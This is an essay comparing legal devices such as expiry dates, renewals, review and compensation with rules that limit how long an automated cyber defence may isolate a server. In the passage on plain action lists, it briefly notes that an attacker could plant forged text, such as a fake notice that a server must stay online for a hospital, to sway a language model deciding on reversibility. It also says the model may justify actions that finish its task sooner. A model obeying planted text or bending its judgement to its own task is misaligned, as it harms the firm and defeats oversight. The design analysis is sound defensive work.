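Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the result depended on what the government called its rule. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years before the state changed its law. The "temporary" ban at Tahoe had lasted almost six by his count, which included a later court order that also stopped building. His objection applies equally to a reversibility class assigned in advance. The label a government gives a ban at the start is only a forecast of how long the ban will last, and the government has a reason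 to choose the label that costs it less.

The majority's answer works for land because an empty plot is still there when the ban ends. It would work less well for a business that fails during the ban, because the owner may get the building back but not the customers.

### A freeze without an end date

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU immobilised the Russian central bank's assets, most of which are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and other investors. Until December 2025, the freeze would lapse unless all 27 member states renewed it every six months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fear that one government might veto a renewal, which would have forced the EU to return the money. A government could have done so for reasons unrelated to whether the freeze was still justified.

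The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) removed that risk. It is based on Article 122(1) of an EU treaty, which allows emergency measures during economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority. According to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026), the regulation describes its measures as "exceptional and temporary", but they can stay in place as long as the economic risks persist. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) reports that, under a draft, the measures would last until Russia ends the war and pays reparations.

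Under the old rules, the assets would have gone back to Russia if the member states failed to agree, but now they stay where they are until the EU decides otherwise. Mayer Brown calls the assets immobilised "temporarily, but indefinitely". *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) calls this "de facto permanent freezing" and argues that the EU used an economic power for a foreign policy purpose, which the treaties do not allow.

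The freeze on Russia's assets can be called temporary because it has a condition for release and the assets still belong to Russia. But the condition has no date and depends partly on payments that Russia may never make, so the freeze could also be called permanent. An instruction to isolate a server until someone releases it likewise has a condition for release but no date.

The dispute was still growing in late 2026. The central bank has challenged the December regulation at the General Court (case T-150/26) and is claiming €200 billion from Euroclear in a Moscow court. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that the EU changed its sanctions rules on 23 July so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. In September the central bank challenged an EU rule blocking its claim, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank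 Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that in November the bank asked a Brussels court to have documents seized at Euroclear's headquarters. The bank alleges that Euroclear and EU institutions worked together on the summer's changes.

Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Its chief executive warned in November that moving them to the EU or another body could bankrupt the company (Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026)). Euroclear has an interest in discouraging such a transfer. Still, the warning suggests that after nearly five years, the institution carrying out the hold may itself be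 at risk if the arrangement changes. The order server has no dependent process of this kind.

### Fourteen days

In some areas, lawmakers have set a numerical limit. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which tells people to stop doing something, without notifying them first, but only if sworn evidence clearly shows that irreparable harm would occur before they could respond. The order must give the date and hour of issue, describe the harm and explain why it is irreparable.

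In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it by up to the same period for good cause and must put the reasons on record. Any longer extension needs the consent of the restrained party, who can also ask the court to lift the order after giving two days' notice to the party that obtained it.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974) that if a judge extends a temporary restraining order beyond its time limit, courts must treat it as a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that requires notice and that the restrained party can appeal. The judge cannot avoid this by continuing to call the order temporary, so the rule addresses the kind of objection that Rehnquist later raised about labels.

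The limit works because a court can normally arrange a hearing within two weeks, at which the other side can finally present its case. It does not mark the moment when harm becomes irreversible. A supplier with enough cash for only a week, like some of Jaguar Land Rover's, could fail well before an order expired. Until 2009 the limit was ten days, but weekends did not count, so it usually came to 14 calendar days. The change to 14 days mostly made the counting simpler.

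This may explain why lawmakers could set a fixed limit here while the Supreme Court would not in *Tahoe-Sierra*. Nobody knew in 1981 how long it would take to write a plan for the lake, and nobody can say when the war in Ukraine will end. A fixed limit suits a measure that only has to last through a task of predictable length, such as checking one security alert when someone is on duty, but not one that has to last until a stolen password is no longer a threat.

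### What needs a judge?

These areas of law use much the same methods to keep temporary measures from becoming permanent. A machine could carry out some parts of each.

| Device | Legal example | What a machine could do | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A restraining order lapses after 14 days | End the measure on time | Choosing the limit |
| Renewal with reasons | A judge extends the order for good cause | End the measure if no renewal arrives | Deciding whether the reasons are good enough |
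| Review | Kadi's challenges to his freeze | Notify a reviewer and supply the evidence | Weighing the evidence |
| Compensation | An applicant for a restraining order gives security | Pay out at an agreed rate | Deciding who was wronged and what they lost |

Expiry is the easiest to automate, since it needs only a clock and a starting time. But a measure can expire before the danger has passed, which is why the EU dropped the six-month limit on its freeze of Russian assets.

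Renewal is harder to automate, because a machine can check that someone has given reasons but not whether those reasons are sound. The Commission would have passed such a check in 2008. It gave Kadi a summary of reasons, invited his comments, replied to them and renewed the freeze on time, yet two courts still found the result unlawful. A machine could at least flag old evidence. For example, a rule that every renewal must cite something from the past five years (an illustrative limit) would have flagged the hiring from 1992, though it could not establish whether newer evidence was true.

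Review depends most on having a judge, or at least someone independent of whoever imposed the measure. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. In Kadi's case, the Commission had only the UN committee's summary, so neither he nor the judges could test the evidence behind it. A security team similarly can't test an alert marked "malicious, confidence 0.9" without seeing the events that produced it.

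Compensation usually has to wait until a judge decides that the measure was wrong, but someone can set the money aside beforehand. American courts normally require anyone seeking a restraining order to post security, in an amount the judge sets, to cover the other side's losses if the order proves unjustified. A retailer and its security provider could similarly agree on a price for each hour of wrongful isolation, and a machine could calculate the bill from how long the isolation lasted. Somebody would still have to decide whether the alarm was false, and customers outside the agreement would get nothing from it.

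The qualifier "as far as possible" is the hardest part of Article 49 to turn into instructions for a machine. A machine could choose the most reversible option from a list of responses that people had already judged effective against a particular kind of attack. Without such a list, it would have to predict how well each response would work against the attacker it was facing and how each would affect everyone else.

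## How can an automatic rule limit itself to actions that stay reversible?

A machine that acts alone needs a rule it can apply within seconds. The rule can set an exact limit even if the risk rises gradually. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easy to obey and enforce, although driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51. "Isolate a server for at most four hours" works in the same way. This limit will sometimes be wrong, because three hours of isolation can do lasting harm in some cases and ten hours can do none in others. Whether the limit is worth using depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are, compared with judging every case separately.

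Lawyers call an instruction with fixed content, such as a speed limit, a rule. They call one that leaves its content to later judgement, such as a ban on driving "unreasonably fast", a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Under a rule, lawmakers work out the right conduct once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each person who has to obey it and each court that applies it must work this out again.

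Rules therefore pay off when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 to write and test a rule about isolation, and $50 to have an analyst judge one alert (both figures are invented). The rule becomes cheaper than the analyst after 600 alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a simulation with 16 automatic actions a day, and at that rate the firm would reach 600 in less than six weeks. A decision like Jaguar Land Rover's to shut down every system may come up once in a company's history, so a detailed rule for it might never recover the cost of writing it.

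Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover, a drawback lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. Kaplow also separates two choices: whether to fix the content of a law in advance, and how detailed to make it. A speed limit that varies with the weather and the type of vehicle is still a rule if someone sets all the limits beforehand. If a four-hour limit proves too crude, a firm can therefore write a more detailed rule instead of handing the decision to a person or a language model.

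### The case for a plain list

The simplest rule is a list of actions that an automatic defence may take on its own, such as throttling or isolating a machine. Anything else, such as wiping a disk, needs a person's approval. There are good reasons to use nothing more complex. Like a reversibility label, a list is quick to look up and easy to inspect. A firm can rehearse every action on a short list before it needs any of them. A bad entry causes the same mistake every time, so staff are likely to notice the pattern and can fix it with one correction.

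A list also leaves no room for argument about whether an action is reversible. If a language model instead decides whether isolating a server would be "reversible in the circumstances", an attacker can plant text for it to read, such as a forged notice that the server must stay online for a hospital. The model may also produce its own justifications for an action that would finish its task sooner. A forged notice has no effect on a list that the attacker can't edit.

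Lists of permitted actions need upkeep. *Model-Based Response Planning Strategies for Autonomic Intrusion Protection* (Iannucci and Abdelwahed, 2018) criticises a related design in which administrators assign a response by hand to every kind of attack. New attacks appear so often that updating the assignments can overwhelm the administrators. A list of permitted actions is easier to maintain because a firm has far fewer possible responses than there are kinds of attack.

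The same command can be harmless in one case and ruinous in another, which is the main objection to a list, as it is to a label. A firm can fix this without giving up the list by writing limits into the entries. An entry such as "isolate for at most four hours, and at most four times a week" is still as binary as "isolate".

A machine can check the longer entry almost as quickly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that controls what a firm's AI agents may do. The software's decision engine checks an action against a whole chain of permissions in less than ten microseconds. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer rules to human judgement, but hardly a reason to prefer short rules to long ones. Short rules are easier to test and audit, because ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 combinations.

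### What AI developers tell their models

Some defences rely on language models, so it matters what developers tell those models about rules and side effects. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly. They think clear rules make most sense where errors would be very serious, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation.

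Automatic isolation can meet all of these conditions. A mistaken shutdown can be expensive, the model in the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulation dismissed some real attacks, and attackers have an obvious reason to manipulate whatever makes the decision.

Askell and Carlsmith also worry that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can change its behaviour broadly. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This is a reason to enforce a limit on holds in separate software instead of training a model to observe it. The constitution also states that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" with powerful AI, but this refers to much larger risks than those to a retailer's server.

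OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in the details of a task themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, because "carefully" has no definite content until someone applies it to a case. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

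*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" has moved from root level, which is reserved for the Spec's own instructions, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The Spec also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action.

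Another instruction, at root level, is to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. A defence that treated a real network as a test could do a lot of damage, and the Hugging Face breach showed that models under evaluation can reach real systems.

A firm that wants a hard limit on holds needs to enforce it through something the model does not control, such as the firewall, rather than rely on a principle that a user may override.

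### Classes and cost budgets

A firm can use any of the following designs, or combine several.

| Rule | Example | What the machine must know | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | May isolate, may not wipe | The name of the action | The same command has different effects |
| Reversibility class | May act alone up to R2 | The action's label | The label is wrong |
| Cost budget | May act if undoing it costs at most $20,000 | Current losses and repair costs | The estimates are wrong, or an attacker distorts them |
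| Maximum duration | Four hours, then release | The time | The danger outlasts the limit |
| Caps on number | Four holds a week, one machine in ten at once | Recent and current holds | An attacker uses up the allowance |
| Check of dependants | No hold that stops payments | What relies on the system | The map of dependants is incomplete |

With a threshold on reversibility class, the firm does not have to list every tool by name, but any labeling error carries over into the rule. The threshold also cannot limit how long a hold lasts if the classes do not account for duration.

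Tallam sorts actions into three classes: compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. Whoever writes the policy assigns the classes and must explicitly authorise non-compensable actions, such as sending an email, which nobody can unsend. The class determines how deliberately someone must approve an action in advance, but a machine may still take an irreversible action that the policy names.

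A cost budget adapts better to circumstances. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent should act alone only if the guaranteed cost of undoing the action is acceptably small, and otherwise ask a person. Their shopping agent can put an item in the cart by itself but may need approval to place the order. They also give a quick test that uses a lower bound on the recovery cost. If this bound exceeds the budget, the agent can reject the action without searching for a recovery plan. An action that passes the test may still cost too much to undo.

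No single time limit could suit every case, because the time a budget allows depends on the hourly loss. Under the earlier cost function, a $20,000 budget lets the defence isolate the order server for 14 hours, or for only three and a quarter hours if a sale raises the loss to $6,000 an hour. For a spare server with the same restoration costs and a loss of $20 an hour, the same budget allows seven days.

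A budget's weakness is that it depends on an estimate of the hourly loss, which an attacker may be able to change. If the defence calculates the loss from the length of the order queue, an attacker can send thousands of fake orders to make the hold look too expensive and get the server released. It is safer for people to calculate the limit beforehand and give it to the machine as a number of hours. An attacker can't influence that limit, but it goes out of date when business changes.

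### Limits on time and number

A machine can enforce a maximum duration with a clock, but if the defence has to send the release command, a hold can last indefinitely when the defence crashes or an attacker disables it. A lease is safer, such as a firewall rule that expires unless the defence renews it.

Tallam already requires something similar for permissions. Every grant of authority to an agent must expire, and an agent that passes on a permission can't make it last longer than its own. Long-running work needs repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record. Tallam does not require pauses to end. Their timeout is optional, and the software treats a refusal as an indefinite pause. A firm could apply the same principle to pauses, so that no renewal could extend a pause beyond the total length a person had approved.

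A cap on repeats is a cruder version of the score in route flap damping. An attacker can use up the week's allowance by triggering four false alarms, so when the defence reaches the cap, it should alert a person and still have a milder response available, such as closing only the connections that nobody needs.

A cap on the share of machines held at once, like the one Amazon has promised for its load balancers, doesn't work well for small groups. In a group of three servers, a 10% cap comes to 0.3 of a server. If the defence rounds this down, it can never isolate any of them, and if it rounds up, it can remove a third of the group. The order server is the only one of its kind, so holding it removes the whole group. For a system like this, a firm has to rely on time limits and on knowing what would stop working during a hold.

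### Checking what depends on the system

Toth and Kruegel (2002) proposed that response software keep a model of which services each user and machine needs, so that it can choose the response that disables the least. Chari, Govindavajhala and colleagues (2004) used the idea in *Elix0r*, a system from IBM's research division, and added a model of how an infection spreads.

They draw the network as service links, each running from a client to a server it uses. Each link's value is what the business loses if a response cuts it. For a mail-order clothing firm, they suggest estimating this value from past revenue on the same kind of day. Where money is hard to estimate, staff can rate a link high, medium or low. A link has a value of zero if the business does not need it and it exists only because of how someone set up the network.

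The order server's $1,000 an hour might divide as follows, with invented figures:

| What loses its connection to the order server | Loss per hour |
|---|---|
| The website | $700 |
| The warehouse system | $200 |
| Two suppliers | $100 |
| An old office computer that still shares files | $0 |

If the attack can spread only through file sharing, the defence can cut that link and lose nothing, but this requires equipment that can block one kind of traffic separately. If the firm's network switch can only turn off the server's whole connection, the other three links are lost too. Chari and colleagues call the value of the link meant to be cut the primary cost and the value of the others the secondary cost. In this example the primary cost is zero and the secondary cost is $1,000 an hour, so a better switch would save $4,000 over a four-hour hold.

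Some attacks can reach a target by several routes. *Elix0r* finds the cheapest set of links to cut to block all of them, using a standard calculation called minimum cut, which is fast even on large networks. Suppose an intruder on the order server could reach the firm's payment database only through the warehouse system. Cutting the link from the order server to the warehouse system costs $200 an hour, and cutting the link from the warehouse system to the database costs $50 an hour. The cheaper cut protects the database but leaves the warehouse system exposed, so the choice depends on which machines the firm wants to protect.

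The system can also work out plans in advance for particular kinds of attack. This suits a defence that has seconds to act, and it lets people inspect the plans beforehand. However, the links and values come from periodic surveys of the network and may be out of date. A hidden dependency, like the one that broke Redshift logins far from Amazon's outage, would be missing from the map. A fixed value per hour also can't represent a supplier that copes for a week and then runs out of cash.

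Chari and colleagues had a person decide whether to start a response, because detection systems raised too many false alarms. Attackers now move too fast for a person to make that decision everywhere, but prepared plans still help, since the person only has to approve one.

Iannucci and Abdelwahed let software plan a whole sequence of responses. It gives each response *x* a penalty and looks for the sequence with the best total:

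penalty = *w*ₜ × *T*(*x*)/*T*max + *w*c × *C*(*x*)/*C*max + *w*ᵢ × *I*(*x*)

*T* is the time it takes to apply the response and *C* is the cost of applying it, each divided by the largest value among the available responses. *I* is the response's impact on service, from 0 to 1, and the three *w*s are weights the firm chooses.

The weights can determine which action has the lower penalty. Suppose quarantine takes 10 seconds, costs nothing to apply and has an impact of 1, while installing a patch takes 600 seconds (the maximum), costs half the maximum and has an impact of 0.1. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.34 for quarantine and 0.53 for the patch. If impact has a weight of 0.8 and time and cost have weights of 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.80 for quarantine and 0.23 for the patch.

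The impact score measures how much slower and less reliable the service is than the firm has promised its customers. It is 1 whenever the service falls below the promised level, so a quarantine that has already pushed the service below that level has the same impact score after ten hours as after one. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in a simple penalty for irreversibility. None of the three terms measures how long a quarantine lasts.

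Two other features of the software would be useful in a rule about holds. First, it matches its response to the strength of the evidence. It ignores weak signals, starts planning preventive steps for stronger ones, uses generic responses against an unidentified attack, and plans a specific response only when it has identified the attack. Second, it records whether it has already quarantined the machine or shut it down. This record covers only the current response, but a weekly cap needs one that covers a longer period.

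In their simulations, planning several steps ahead always gave better results than choosing the best single step. This is probably true of holds too, because planning a defence only for the next hour leaves out what happens when the hold is released.

### When the time runs out

A rule with a time limit must specify what happens if the limit passes before anyone has decided whether the alarm was real. The defence can release the system or keep holding it, and Tallam provides for both. A "pause" may have a timeout, after which the agent's work resumes. An "escalate" command sends the decision to a person or a more senior agent and keeps the work suspended until an answer arrives. A "defer" command waits for a condition to be met, up to a deadline, then reassesses the case and often pauses or escalates.

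Resuming by default can be risky. In one of Tallam's examples, an agent about to take a high-impact action pauses while the software rechecks its permissions. If that pause has a time limit and the check outlasts it, the action goes ahead unless another rule stops it. An attacker who can slow down the check can therefore bypass it.

Releasing the server after four hours makes sense if most alarms are false, but a real attacker who knows about the limit only has to stay quiet until then. A firm can use the time to copy evidence and change the server's passwords, then release the server in stages. Tallam's "narrow" command lets an agent continue with fewer permissions, and a defence could likewise reconnect only the links the business needs. This won't stop an intruder who can work through those links, or who has a stolen administrator password that nobody can safely reset.

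Continuing a hold makes sense when each hour of it costs little. Isolating the $20-an-hour spare server from 02:00 on Saturday to 09:00 on Monday costs $1,100 in lost business, while isolating the order server for the same period costs $55,000, so the two machines should have different defaults. The danger is that people forget about the hold, as happened with some tourniquets in Ukraine. Daily reminders would help only if somebody reads them.

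A rule that asks a person whether to release or keep holding still needs a default, because the person may be asleep or away. Microsoft's product has one, since its isolation expires by itself. The defence can make an answer more likely by calling when the hold begins instead of when it expires, which gives it four hours to find someone. It can also call several people. If each of three people answers with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that nobody answers is 0.3³, or 2.7%. On a public holiday they may all be away together, so the real chance is higher.

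Whether postponement is worthwhile depends on what will happen in the meantime. Suppose that at 06:00 the alarm is real with probability *p*, and that releasing the order server would then lead to a loss of $100,000. Someone will settle the matter within the next four hours with probability *q*. Extending the hold by four hours costs $4,000, and it prevents the loss only if the attack is real and someone settles it in time. The extension is worthwhile if:

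*p* × *q* × 100,000 > 4,000

If someone is certain to determine whether the alert is a real attack, a 4% chance that it is real is enough to justify the extension. If there is only an even chance that someone will determine this, the threshold rises to 8%. If nobody will investigate and the defence will release the server anyway, the extension only delays any attack by four hours and is never worth the money. A rule should therefore allow an extension only if a person, or an automatic scan that could settle whether the attack is real, is already working on the alert.

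### A rule for the order server

With the invented figures used so far, the retailer's rule could be:

1. After a sufficiently strong alert, the defence may isolate the order server for up to four hours. It starts calling the people on duty at once.
2. If a person or a scan is still working on the alert after four hours, the defence may renew the hold once. The hold must end no later than 7 hours and 50 minutes after it began, before the agent's permission can lapse.
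3. If nobody has decided by then, the defence reconnects the server to the website, the warehouse, the suppliers, the bank and the machine that renews its permission. All other connections stay closed until a person decides. The same applies after four hours if there is no renewal.
4. The defence may impose at most four four-hour holds in any seven days, and a renewed hold counts as two. The agent must have renewed its permission between one hold and the next.
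5. Anything further needs a person's approval.

On Saturday, the defence isolates the server at 02:00, renews the hold at 06:00 while a scan is running, and reconnects the business links at 09:50. The total cost is about $8,300, and the rule caps the cost of any one hold at $8,500. Some connections stay closed with no end date, but this partial isolation costs little because the business doesn't need them. A firm that had to clear its backlog by 10:00, as in the earlier example, could not allow the renewal.

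Four ordinary holds cost $18,000, which is within the $20,000 the firm is willing to lose. Four renewed holds would cost $34,000, but renewed holds count double, so the defence can impose at most two, for $17,000.

The limit applies to any seven-day period because, if the allowance reset every Monday, the defence could impose four holds on Sunday and four more on Monday, at a cost of $36,000. The condition about the permission prevents the defence from releasing the server for a few seconds and isolating it again. Without that condition, four holds in a row would amount to a single 16-hour hold, which costs $22,000 because the permission lapses.

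The rule is too lenient during a sale. If the firm loses $6,000 an hour, a single four-hour hold on a false alarm costs $24,500, but the rule permits the hold because its limit is set in hours rather than dollars. The budget would have required a release after three and a quarter hours.

The rule is too strict when a real attack begins on a weekend and nobody answers. Suppose the intruder stays quiet until the defence reconnects the server, then uses the link to the warehouse to steal $100,000. Keeping the server isolated until 09:00 on Monday would have cost $61,000, including restoration. That is about three times the $20,000 the firm was willing to lose to a hold, but much less than the theft cost. The firm set that limit with false alarms in mind, but the rule also applies it to real attacks.

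The value of fixing either mistake depends on how often it happens. Suppose the firm has 20 such alarms a year, one in ten is real, and one call in ten goes unanswered. The weekend mistake then happens about once every five years and costs an average of $20,000 a year. If a second person on call would prevent it, the firm should be willing to pay up to $20,000 a year for one.

If sales take up a tenth of the year, false alarms will interrupt them nearly twice a year. Each of those holds costs $4,500 more than the firm's limit, for a total excess of about $8,000 a year. This mistake is much easier to fix, because someone only has to enter the sale dates in a calendar. The defence could then limit holds on those days to three hours and count one hold as the whole week's allowance.
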